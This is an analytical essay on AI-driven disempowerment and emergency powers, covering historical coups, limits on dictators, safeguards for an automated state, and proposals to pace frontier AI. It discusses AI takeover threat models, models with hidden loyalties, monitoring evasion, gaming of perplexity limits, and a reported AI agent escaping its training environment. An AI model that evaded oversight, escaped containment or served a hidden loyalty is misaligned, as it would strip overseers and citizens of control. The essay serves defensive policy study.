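People could also lose control without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. In the United States, wages have been about 60 per cent of output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent.

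If AI takes over people's work, the government no longer depends on them for taxes and labor. A government funded by taxes on AI companies loses less when it neglects schools or restricts the right to strike. It can also use AI to replace police officers who might refuse an order. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret may become too complicated for citizens to challenge. Elections could continue even as officials increasingly follow AI advice that neither they nor voters can check.

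Kulveit and colleagues expect each change to make the others harder to resist, even if nobody wants the outcome. Voters might want a law to protect wages, for example, but the companies that profit from replacing workers would have more money to spend on lobbying and advertising against it. A country that refused to automate its army or its economy would fear falling behind a country that automated.

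People might lose power and still live comfortably for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off but no longer steer events, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet their basic needs because AI outbids them for land and energy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for permanence: people must have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. By that standard, a parliament that follows AI advice every day has not been disempowered if it could still dismiss the adviser and manage without it. That ability is worth testing in practice, as a hospital tests its emergency generator.

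The main historical comparison is with rentier states, which fund themselves from sources such as oil instead of taxing their citizens. In May 2024 the emir of Kuwait, where citizens pay no income tax, dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, though most Kuwaitis remained prosperous. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI models, argues from such cases that governments should pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The paper overstates the comparison by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue of the last two.

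Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries from before they became dependent on oil or minerals, and found no general tendency for this income to make them less democratic. Other researchers disagree, especially about the period since the 1970s. A country that already has strong courts and parties when the money arrives seems much more likely to stay democratic, which is a reason to strengthen those institutions early.

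*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Retired people are good evidence for this view. They do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians in most rich democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. But their votes are counted and their pensions paid by human officials, many of whom have retired parents. If machines did that work for a government that had stopped caring about elections, pensioners would have little to bargain with. The vote can probably protect people whose labour nobody needs, as long as the officials who enforce the result are independent of the losing side.

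### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička doubts that this slide would go unopposed. He complains that the gradual scenarios leave out conflict, and he objects to the assumption that AI would spread similarly everywhere. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws, labour markets and ideas of what the state should do, so people in one could see what was going wrong in another. He also expects AI to create its own political camps, with people who depend on AI companies for their living defending those companies and people who lost their work or independence organising against them.

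Many of the people now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than farm labourers were in 1830. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI, at a time when the studios still needed their scripts.

Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that AI would help governments foresee protests and shape opinion, and that each institution people might use to fight back would also be under pressure. This is possible, but they give little evidence for it. Governments with extensive surveillance still get surprised. In November 2022, for example, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against the government's Covid restrictions, and within two weeks the government had dropped most of them.

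Jedlička describes a "social singularity", in which people react to AI before the breakthrough arrives. Their reaction may not stop the technology but only change how companies develop it or how governments control it. He warns against taking comfort from the past, because the societies that survived for us to study are the ones that corrected themselves in time.

His argument makes a quiet and universal slide less likely, but it makes an open struggle more likely, and governments ask for emergency powers during such struggles. In established democracies between 1973 and 2018, emergencies declared over domestic conflicts and other man-made events were associated with a decline in democracy, while those declared over natural disasters were not. Mass strikes against automation, or sabotage of data centres, would belong to the first group. Resistance could therefore provide the pretext for the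 kind of coup that Davidson and his co-authors describe. It could also save a society from the quiet slide, particularly if it came early, while strikes could still do economic damage. Whether the overall danger becomes smaller depends largely on what the law lets a government do in an emergency.

### How Rome's limits on dictators failed

In an emergency, either of the Roman Republic's two consuls, who led the government for one-year terms, could name a dictator whom the other officials had to obey. According to tradition, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC to serve as dictator, defeated an invading tribe and resigned after sixteen days.

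Many accounts say a Roman dictator could serve for no more than six months. This may never have been a firm rule, because some dictators served longer, and in Livy's history one of them objects to such a limit as an innovation. Custom required a dictator to resign as soon as he finished the task for which the consul had named him. He needed the Senate's permission to draw money from the treasury. The other officials stayed in office, and the tribunes could still oppose him, at least inside the city. His soldiers were citizens with their own farms to go back to.

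The system worked for about three centuries, and after 202 BC the Romans stopped appointing dictators. By the time the title returned, the army had changed. Many soldiers now served for years under one general and relied on him for plunder and land. When Sulla marched on Rome in 88 BC, all but one of his senior officers reportedly refused to go with him, but the soldiers followed him. After winning a civil war in 82 BC, he had the citizens pass a law that made him dictator without a time limit and approved the killings of his opponents.

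Sulla resigned the dictatorship within three years. Caesar became dictator for eleven days in 49 BC, then for a year, then for ten years, and early in 44 BC for life. Senators murdered him that March, and Mark Antony had the office abolished. That did not prevent one-man rule, because Augustus turned down the dictatorship in 22 BC but ruled for another 35 years with powers he had collected from other offices.

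For an age of AI, the most useful comparison is with Sulla's officers. Their refusal did not stop him because the soldiers could act without them. Senior officers who command machines would also be unable to stop a head of state by refusing if the machines took orders directly from the head of state as well.

### A rising bar for renewal

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a modern version of the time limit in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). A president could act alone for a week or two, until the legislature had met and voted. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two months. The next extension would need 60 per cent of the votes, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. In a legislature of 100 members, ending the emergency would take 50 members at the first vote but only 21 at the fourth.

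This design is meant to keep renewal from becoming a habit. Israel's parliament declared a state of emergency in 1948 that has never ended. *Permanent Emergency*, a comparison of constitutions, describes how parliament's yearly vote on renewal became routine when it should have been a chance to reconsider. Israel has had contested elections and changes of government throughout, so a permanent emergency is not the same as lock-in. But the emergency powers remain available to any later government that wants to abuse them.

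Ackerman's rule might have changed what happened in Turkey. After a failed coup in July 2016, the government declared an emergency, which parliament renewed seven times, for three months each time. In April 2017, while the emergency was in force, voters narrowly approved constitutional changes that gave the president far more power. The two parties that supported the emergency held about 65 per cent of the seats, enough to meet Ackerman's 60 per cent threshold but not the higher threshold after that. Under his timetable, the emergency would have lapsed around the beginning of December 2016, four months before the referendum.

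A ban on amending the constitution during an emergency could have had a similar effect. Albert and Roznai, in *Emergency Unamendability*, ask whether constitutions should include one, as Spain's already does. Such a ban would stop a government from using public fear or a surge in its popularity to change the constitution permanently. President George W. Bush's approval, for example, reached 90 per cent after the 2001 attacks. The ban would also block changes that the emergency had shown to be necessary. Most such changes can wait a few months, but perhaps not if technology is moving ten times faster than usual.

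High thresholds fail if the government can choose who votes. The German parliament passed the Enabling Act of 1933 by 444 votes to 94. That was 83 per cent of the votes cast, enough to clear even Ackerman's highest threshold, but the government had kept out all 81 Communist members and arrested some of the Social Democrats. The 444 votes were only 69 per cent of all 647 seats. A threshold should therefore be a share of all seats, including those of members who are in prison. The act was also due to expire after four years, but by then parliament consisted only of Hitler's party and its guests, who renewed it.

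### What has happened after 850 emergencies

In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and classed 115 as unlawful. Autocratic governments broke their own constitutions more often than democratic ones. Unlawful declarations were also more common where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the emergency. Perhaps governments that expect the chamber to refuse don't ask for its approval. But a stricter constitution also gives a government more rules to break, so the same conduct may count as lawful in one country and unlawful in another.

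The pandemic partly reversed the pattern. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies in 2020 and 2021 were substantially more likely in democracies. The risk was also higher in countries with a stronger rule of law and in those whose constitutions gave the government more emergency powers. Democracies evidently break their own rules when they are frightened enough and in a hurry, as they probably would be in a technological singularity.

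*Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) examined 850 emergencies and found that many countries recovered their earlier civil liberties and institutions very quickly. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power, and some countries may never have recovered. This is a correlation, and countries that write sweeping powers into their constitutions may have had weaker protections to begin with. It is still the most direct evidence available that the scope of emergency powers affects how long they last.

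Between 1990 and 2011, natural disasters killed more people, for a given number affected, in countries whose constitutions gave governments more emergency powers. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of this difference. The result was the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, so the constitution may only reflect another cause, such as a habit of silencing critics who would have reported that relief wasn't arriving. Whatever the cause, these data don't support the idea that a government must be able to suspend rights in order to rescue people.

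Written guarantees have a mixed record too. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) found that governments restricted the press after terrorist attacks to the same extent whether or not the constitution protected press freedom or the independence of judges. The Israel Democracy Institute compared South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, and identified formal emergency powers as one of the main ways rulers there weakened democracy. South Korea's democracy survived its emergency because enough people inside and outside the state refused to cooperate.

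### Safeguards when machines carry out the orders

An expiry date works today because people act on it. Once a power has lapsed, an official who uses it risks prosecution, and a bank may refuse to release funds for it. If AI systems did the work of those officials, the systems themselves would need to enforce the expiry date. For example, systems for surveillance or crowd control could require an authorisation that runs out unless parliament issues a new one. Ackerman's votes would then determine whether the systems could keep operating. This would not work if the president's staff could change the software, so someone else would have to control updates.

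The other safeguards therefore depend on dividing control of AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends that democracies spread data centres and the chip supply chain among several countries, and that many parties keep access to the most capable AI. Davidson and his co-authors want armies to buy AI from more than one developer. How much this helps depends on what a plotter needs. Suppose three separate organisations control a country's military AI, and each has a 10 per cent chance of falling into the wrong hands. If these risks are independent, a plot has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting the AI it needs when it needs all three organisations, and about a 27 per cent chance when any one is enough.

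| What a coup requires | Chance that it becomes possible |
|---|---|
| All three systems | 0.1 per cent |
| Any two of them | 2.8 per cent |
| Any one of them | 27 per cent |

If a single organisation controlled the systems, the chance of a coup would be 10 per cent. Dividing them among three organisations makes a coup much harder if none can carry one out alone, but nearly three times as likely if each can. These figures assume that the three organisations are independent, which they would not be if all three used the same model with the same hidden loyalty.

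Courts can declare an order void, but someone has to enforce the judgment. When investigators came to arrest Yoon on 3 January 2025, his security guards blocked them for more than five hours, and they gave up. Twelve days later a much larger force of police returned, most of the guards stood aside, and the arrest went ahead. By then the guards had had time to consider that they could lose their pensions or go to prison. Those risks would not deter machine guards. A court's authority over an automated state would depend on whether the machines had been built to obey the court, and on whether the judges had their own experts and AI systems to check this.

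Davidson and his co-authors consider AI that refuses unlawful orders one of the most important protections. Some companies have started to train their models to do this. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models (2026) compares them to soldiers who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and asks them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Such a system could be better than a human army in some ways, because every copy would refuse at once and nobody could bribe or threaten it.

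Whoever controls a model's training can remove its refusal to obey illegal orders, in every copy at once. 100,000 copies of one model lack the differences in conscience found in an army of 100,000 people. Outside inspectors would have to test the systems for hidden loyalties, but nobody yet has a reliable method for finding them. A government might also insist on military versions without the restriction, arguing that weapons that check whether an order is legal will lose to weapons that don't.

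An AI that checked only whether an order was lawful would have obeyed Hitler after the Enabling Act of March 1933 and Sulla after the law that made him dictator in 82 BC. The AI would also need to refuse to help with certain acts even when they were legal, such as cancelling an election, arresting legislators or ignoring the highest court. People would have to agree on the list of such acts in advance and keep it short, because a long list would give the AI a veto over ordinary politics.

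Of these safeguards, divided control seems the most likely to survive automation, if no single part can win alone. Expiry dates and courts can work if somebody outside the government controls the machines that enforce them. Refusal by AI helps, but it is too easy to remove to rely on alone. Countries could also keep enough people in the police and army that no government could use force at home without them. This would cost money and make the forces somewhat slower, and generals would worry more about foreign enemies than about their own government. A country could limit these drawbacks by requiring human crews only for operations at home.

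### Fast government with narrow powers

All these limits slow a government down, and earlier crises suggest that a weak state is also dangerous. Russia in the 1990s could not pay its doctors on time. If an engineered disease were spreading, a government might have only days to close airports and take over factories, and a minority of 21 per cent seeking party advantage could end the effort too soon.

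Much of the conflict disappears if the law separates the powers a government needs in an emergency from those that let it stay in office. Control over money, medicines, factories and travel helps in most emergencies, but the power to postpone elections, dismiss judges, censor the press or arrest members of parliament helps in hardly any. The power to suspend rights has the worst record. A constitution could give the government the first group of powers almost at once and withhold the second altogether.

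How often to vote is harder to settle. Two months seemed short to Ackerman, but if technology moved ten times faster, that period would bring twenty months' worth of change. A government could replace much of its army or civil service with AI before the second vote, and a vote to end the emergency would not bring those people back. Shorter terms would help, though a parliament that votes every week may soon stop paying attention, as Israel's did when it voted once a year. Separate rules for irreversible steps would be safer. A government could use whatever AI it liked during an emergency, but any transfer of police, military or judicial work from people to machines would end with the emergency, and the people would keep their posts and their training until then.

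## Buying time and seeing trouble early

If the technology moved more slowly, a parliament that votes on an emergency every two months would have less to catch up with. It would also have more time if someone noticed the trouble before the emergency began. But slowing down is also risky, because the longer a society spends at a dangerous stage, the more chances there are for disaster to strike.

### When faster growth is safer

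*Existential Risk and Growth*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell (2024), uses a model to argue that faster growth usually makes humanity safer in the long run. An existential catastrophe is one that ends humanity or ruins its future for good. In simplified form, the yearly risk of one is

risk = kA^α x^β

Here k is a constant, A is the level of technology, and x is the share of possible output that people consume. They give up the rest to be safer, for example by doing without a profitable but dangerous product.

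Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people still consume everything, the risk doubles. If they consume only 60 per cent, the risk falls to 72 per cent of its old level (2 × 0.6²), and they still consume a fifth more than before. Richer people are more willing to give up consumption for safety, because extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have a better future to lose. The risk therefore rises at first and later falls, and faster growth makes the safer period come sooner. If β were smaller than α, people would have to consume less and less to keep the risk from rising.

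The table shows a hypothetical dangerous period that lasts 50 years at the ordinary pace.

| Pace | Years of danger | Yearly risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 0.5% | 22% |
| Twice as fast, same yearly risk | 25 | 0.5% | 12% |
| Twice as fast, yearly risk doubles | 25 | 1% | 22% |
| Twice as fast, yearly risk quadruples | 25 | 2% | 40% |
| Twice as fast, yearly risk doubles, protection still takes 50 years | 50 | 1% | 40% |

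Speed can raise or lower the total risk, depending on how it affects the yearly risk. If the yearly risk is proportional to speed to the power ζ, the total is roughly proportional to speed to the power ζ − 1. Greater speed therefore lowers the total when ζ is below 1, as it would be if the danger came from weapons that already exist. It raises the total when ζ is above 1, as it might be if hurried engineers skipped tests or rivals had no time to negotiate.

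The last row matters most for AI. In the model, a single planner adjusts safety for the whole world at once, whereas the EU needed 39 months for its AI Act. If protection depends mainly on laws and treaties, doubling the speed of technological progress does little to make that protection arrive sooner.

None of this supports a permanent stop. A society that stayed at a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent for 500 years would have a 92 per cent chance of catastrophe. A one-year pause at that level adds about half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, so it is worthwhile only if the work done that year lowers later risk by more than that.

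### Protection before danger

A society can also change the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002, Bostrom called this differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that protect people and holding back those that endanger them. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) adds that a protective technology may make a dangerous one safer, defend against it or replace it. For example, a lock that stops anyone from arming a stolen warhead makes the warhead safer, a vaccine defends against an engineered virus, and a solar panel replaces a coal plant.

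Suppose a tool for designing pathogens will arrive in five years, and cheap sensors that detect new pathogens will arrive in eight. The world would be exposed for three years. Doubling the speed of all research would cut that to a year and a half, but delaying the tool by a year and bringing the sensors forward by a year would cut it to one. Governments would also have six years to prepare for the tool, instead of two and a half.

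The policy requires someone to know in advance which research protects people, which is often unclear. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human judgments of its behaviour, partly to make AI safer. The same approach later helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, which set off a commercial race. The policy is easier to apply to things with few other uses, such as stockpiles of protective masks.

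### A speed limit for AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, the leading AI companies began to ask for limits on themselves. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing harm could keep up. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November. It gives keeping people in control as a reason both to build AI and to limit it.

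They propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a comment on the post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is too harsh on the principle but fair about what the proposal would require of companies now.

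The suggested measure is perplexity. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, their product is 0.1, and the perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.1, or about 2.15. The model is about as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

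In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for the measure eight days before Altman and Brockman's post. He thinks that AI's abilities come mainly from this one process of prediction, and that tracking it is therefore the key to understanding progress. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on a set of OpenAI's own program code. If the logarithm is the natural one, the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, though he does not know which, at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a typical probability of about 50 per cent.

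He wants companies to agree not to cross a first limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough, for example by finding a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. The measure has a clear advantage over limits on computing power, which can miss highly capable models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, the threshold in California's 2025 law on advanced AI, and some of them were among the most capable models at the time.

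### What the loss leaves out

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but objected that the measure leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. In this stage, a model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for doing them well.

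According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. OpenAI's own curve supports the objection. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss could have allowed nearly all the progress made in those years.

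Kaplan also expects companies to shift their effort to reinforcement learning if the limit covers only pretraining. He thinks this could make AI more likely to act against people's intentions, because a badly designed training task can reward cheating. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

A company could also game the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but a single Z in the test would give it infinite perplexity, because it assigns that letter zero probability. It would be harder to spot a model that gives a probability of one in a million to a symbol that makes up 1 per cent of the test. Its loss would rise from 0.69 to about 0.82, which would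 hide more than two fifths of the gap between the model and GPT-3.5, and the model would only have to avoid the symbol in its own writing.

Even honest scores are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. If one model predicts a word as a single token with a loss of 0.9, and another predicts it as two tokens with a loss of 0.45 each, they are equally good, even though the second has half the loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters would solve this. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily prepare a common test, though it would have to keep the text secret so that companies couldn't train on it.

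Kaplan would track three other things alongside the loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but harder to reduce to one number. A low loss is best treated as a reason to inspect a model more closely. Using it as the only limit would encourage companies to improve their models in other ways.

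### A waiting period

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, tests and audits, outside evaluators working within the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace overall. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

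A fixed wait changes the timing of an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first generation of AI takes 90 days to build its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. Without a wait, infinitely many generations would fit into 180 days.

| Wait after each generation | Time for ten generations |
|---|---|
| None | 180 days |
| 14 days | 320 days |
| 60 days | 780 days |
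| 90 days | 1,080 days |

Any fixed wait between generations stops the intervals from shrinking towards zero, so the finite-time singularity disappears. The wait hardly matters at first, when each generation takes months, but it eventually makes up nearly all of each interval. A company could weaken the rule by making each generation a larger improvement or by calling a new model an update to an old one. People and older models would also keep working during the wait.

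### Holding rivals to a limit

Naval treaties offer a precedent. In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. They then competed to build cruisers, which the treaty restricted in size but not in number, much as Kaplan expects AI companies to compete in reinforcement learning. A 1930 treaty limited the cruisers of Britain, the United States and Japan, but Japan understated the weight of some of its new ships and left the treaty system at the end of 1936. Still, the limits prevented a battleship race for more than a decade.

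Inspectors of AI companies would need far better access than naval attachés had. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training programs and data, and to retrain a model briefly to check whether its developer has hidden some of its ability. It may still be unclear whether a company that changes its training method for ordinary reasons has cheated, so someone would have to settle disputes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a start, with measures of how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company. But a regulator would have trouble defending a penalty if, like METR in its study of Anthropic, it could see the evidence but wasn't free to publish most of it.

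The less likely violators are to be caught, the larger the penalty must be to deter them. Suppose breaking a limit earns a company $10 billion if nobody notices and nothing if inspectors do. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine must exceed $10 billion to deter the company. If they catch nine out of ten, about $1.1 billion is enough. A country that breaks an agreement cannot simply be fined, so its rivals would need to detect the breach and respond before it gave a decisive advantage.

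Companies have some reason to want common rules. Constantin reports that an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment at OpenAI, and that in September the company paused training and testing of its strongest models. OpenAI says the pause put it at a disadvantage to its competitors. A shared rule would apply the same limits to them. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether governments should let the industry police itself, and observes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. A limit can preserve the leader's position, so a public authority should set it and consult smaller companies and people who don't build AI.

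A limit can also lead companies to accumulate better methods without using them, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. A thief, or a company that broke the agreement, could then use those methods to advance very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because the delay would give people time, and governments could lift the limit gradually. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would give at least as much attention to the share of AI development done by AI and to whether monitoring is improving. If monitoring does not improve, the delay will have achieved very little.

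### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, proposes using such delays to prepare. She argues that nobody can keep a dangerous capability in a few hands forever, because the cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling. She calls the period between the first model with that ability and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. If a model costs $1 billion to build today and the cost falls tenfold each year, a group with $1 million will be able to build its equal in three years. Governments can use those years to fix software, screen orders for dangerous DNA and prepare hospitals.

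This plan does not require permanent control over who may own computers, so it avoids much of the surveillance that Bostrom considered. But it works only if people use the extra time. Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows on 14 March 2017. Fifty-nine days later, the WannaCry program exploited that flaw on more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, because many organisations had not installed the fix. The buffer is also useless if a developer keeps the new capability secret, or if an overhang lets everyone else catch up at once. For a few threats, such as a pathogen that no vaccine can stop, three years may be too short.

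### Slower recovery as a warning

More time would help most if people knew where the next failure was likely. Ecologists and climate scientists look for critical slowing down, a tendency for a system near a tipping point to recover more slowly from small shocks. In the simplest case, a disturbance x shrinks at a rate λ:

dx/dt = −λx

After a year, a fraction e^(−λ) of a disturbance remains, where λ is the yearly rate of recovery. If small random shocks keep arriving, this fraction is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between one year's value and the next. The autocorrelation therefore rises as recovery slows. The swings also get larger, because shocks accumulate before the system has recovered.

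| Recovery rate λ | Autocorrelation | Variance (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 10 |

The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2021) looked for this pattern among the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*. Tree rings in surviving timbers can show the year a tree was felled, so archaeologists can track construction year by year over centuries. Scheffer's team found signs of critical slowing down before repeated transformations in which people abandoned many settlements and changed how they lived. Other archaeological evidence points to growing violence as these transformations approached, and in some cases growing inequality. A drought may then have triggered a change to which the society was already vulnerable.

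This is unusually good evidence for an ancient society, but it covers only a few transformations, and the researchers already knew their dates. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings warned that chance fluctuations can look like warnings when researchers choose systems to study because they collapsed. A government would also need to know how often building activity recovered slowly and no transformation followed.

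The method is much weaker when change is fast, because there are fewer yearly figures to work with. With 60 yearly figures and a true autocorrelation of 0.6, the typical error of the estimate is about 0.1. With ten figures it is about 0.25, so a real rise from 0.4 to 0.6 could easily go undetected. A new technology also has no earlier normal period for comparison.

The equation for rate-induced tipping shows a more basic problem, which is that recovery doesn't slow before a sudden jump in the speed of change. With a speed limit of 4, the recovery rate falls from 3.5 when technology changes at a speed of 1 to 2 at a speed of 3 and 0.6 at a speed of 3.9. If the speed rose gradually, this slower recovery would give a warning. But if it jumped from 1 to 5, the system would recover quickly from every shock until the jump, then run away about 2.6 units of time later.

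Institutions could partly avoid this problem by using measures that change daily or weekly. A hospital could record how long it takes to return to normal after a computer failure, and a court could record how long it takes to clear a sudden rise in cases. If these times lengthened in many places at once, officials would have a reason to add staff or slow the change, even without knowing when any tipping point would come.

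### A forecasting system for the whole planet

Zhang and colleagues propose collecting people's judgments about the future as well. They present *Save 2050* as a step towards the homeostatic awakening that Wong and Bartlett hoped for. Anyone, including an AI system, could register a forecast with its date, place, probability, conditions and evidence. A forecast could cite others, so a prediction about migration might draw on one about energy policy.

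AI tools would turn vague statements into checkable claims. Simulations would then combine these claims into several possible futures, each with its assumptions shown, instead of a single average. Users could ask what is likely to happen in a given place and year, or what would happen if they changed a policy. The system would periodically close forecasts that events had settled, revise the rest and keep the old versions, so that people could see what it had predicted and why the forecasts changed.

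Forecasters would earn money or reputation for being right, and could share the reward with those whose forecasts they had used. But at a discount rate of 5 per cent, a $100 prize paid in 2050 is worth only about $31 in 2026. Zhang and colleagues therefore want to score long-range forecasts along the way, much as futures exchanges settle gains and losses every day. The scores would depend partly on intermediate events and partly on how a forecast compares with other people's. They admit that such scores are not firmly tied to the actual outcome. A futures price has to meet the market price on the day of delivery, but forecasts for 2050 can follow prevailing opinion for two decades before the outcome is known.

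Adding more forecasters doesn't remove errors they share. If 1,000 people each have a typical error of 20 percentage points and their errors are independent, their average will be off by about 0.6 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it will be off by about 14 points, however many more people join. The errors of AI forecasters trained on the same data could easily be that correlated, so the proposal would pay more to forecasters who differ from the rest.

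The hardest problem arises when people believe a forecast and act on it, because their actions change the risk. Suppose a famine has an 80 per cent chance if nobody predicts it, and each 10 points of publicly forecast risk bring enough aid to lower the true risk by 6 points. A forecast of 80 per cent would then be wrong, because it would cut the risk to 32 per cent. The only accurate forecast is 50 per cent, which would lower the risk by 30 points, to 50 per cent. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that forecasters can often allow for the effect of a public forecast in this way.

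The problem is worse in Jedlička's example of a bank run. Publishing a forecast of either a 5 per cent or a 95 per cent risk of failure might make that forecast come true, and whoever published it would then be choosing the outcome.

Zhang and colleagues suggest conditional forecasts, such as the risk of famine with and without aid. These are much more useful to a government, but only one of the conditions will occur, so nobody can directly check the forecast for the other. They also want rival simulators and a decentralised system that anyone can audit or copy. Their hope that this system would represent a "planetary collective consciousness" is the weakest part of the proposal, since an average of forecasts measures what people expect, not what they want. Smaller versions limited to questions with clear answers, such as when AI will pass a particular test, would be easier to check and much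 less tempting to manipulate.

### Getting a government to act

In August 2010 the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network began warning of a food crisis in the Horn of Africa. Large-scale aid arrived only after the United Nations declared a famine in Somalia in July 2011, and about 260,000 people died. When similar warnings came in late 2016, donors acted within months. No famine followed, though tens of thousands of people still died. The forecast was good both times, but by 2016 donors remembered the deaths that the earlier delay had caused.

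Nobody will have such a memory of an unprecedented crisis, and officials have reasons to wait. If spending $1 billion would prevent a loss of $20 billion, a government should act whenever the chance of that loss is above 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, 19 out of 20 alarms will be false, and voters may punish officials for each one. In 1976 American health officials feared a deadly influenza epidemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, the vaccine appeared to cause a rare form of paralysis in a few hundred people, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job.

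One remedy is to agree on the response before a warning comes. In July 2020 the United Nations released money for people on a Bangladeshi floodplain when a forecast passed a fixed level, before the water reached its peak. Officials had already settled the level, the sum and the recipients, so they did not have to persuade donors that this flood would be bad.

An AI law could work the same way. If independent evaluators found that they could no longer monitor a company's models, training beyond the current level would stop automatically until the company restored monitoring or a public body voted to let training resume. This would move the burden of proof from officials, who carry it under most present rules, to the company. Legislators should confine the automatic response to the companies and their models, so that a false alarm only delays progress by some months and gives the government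 no new power over anyone else.
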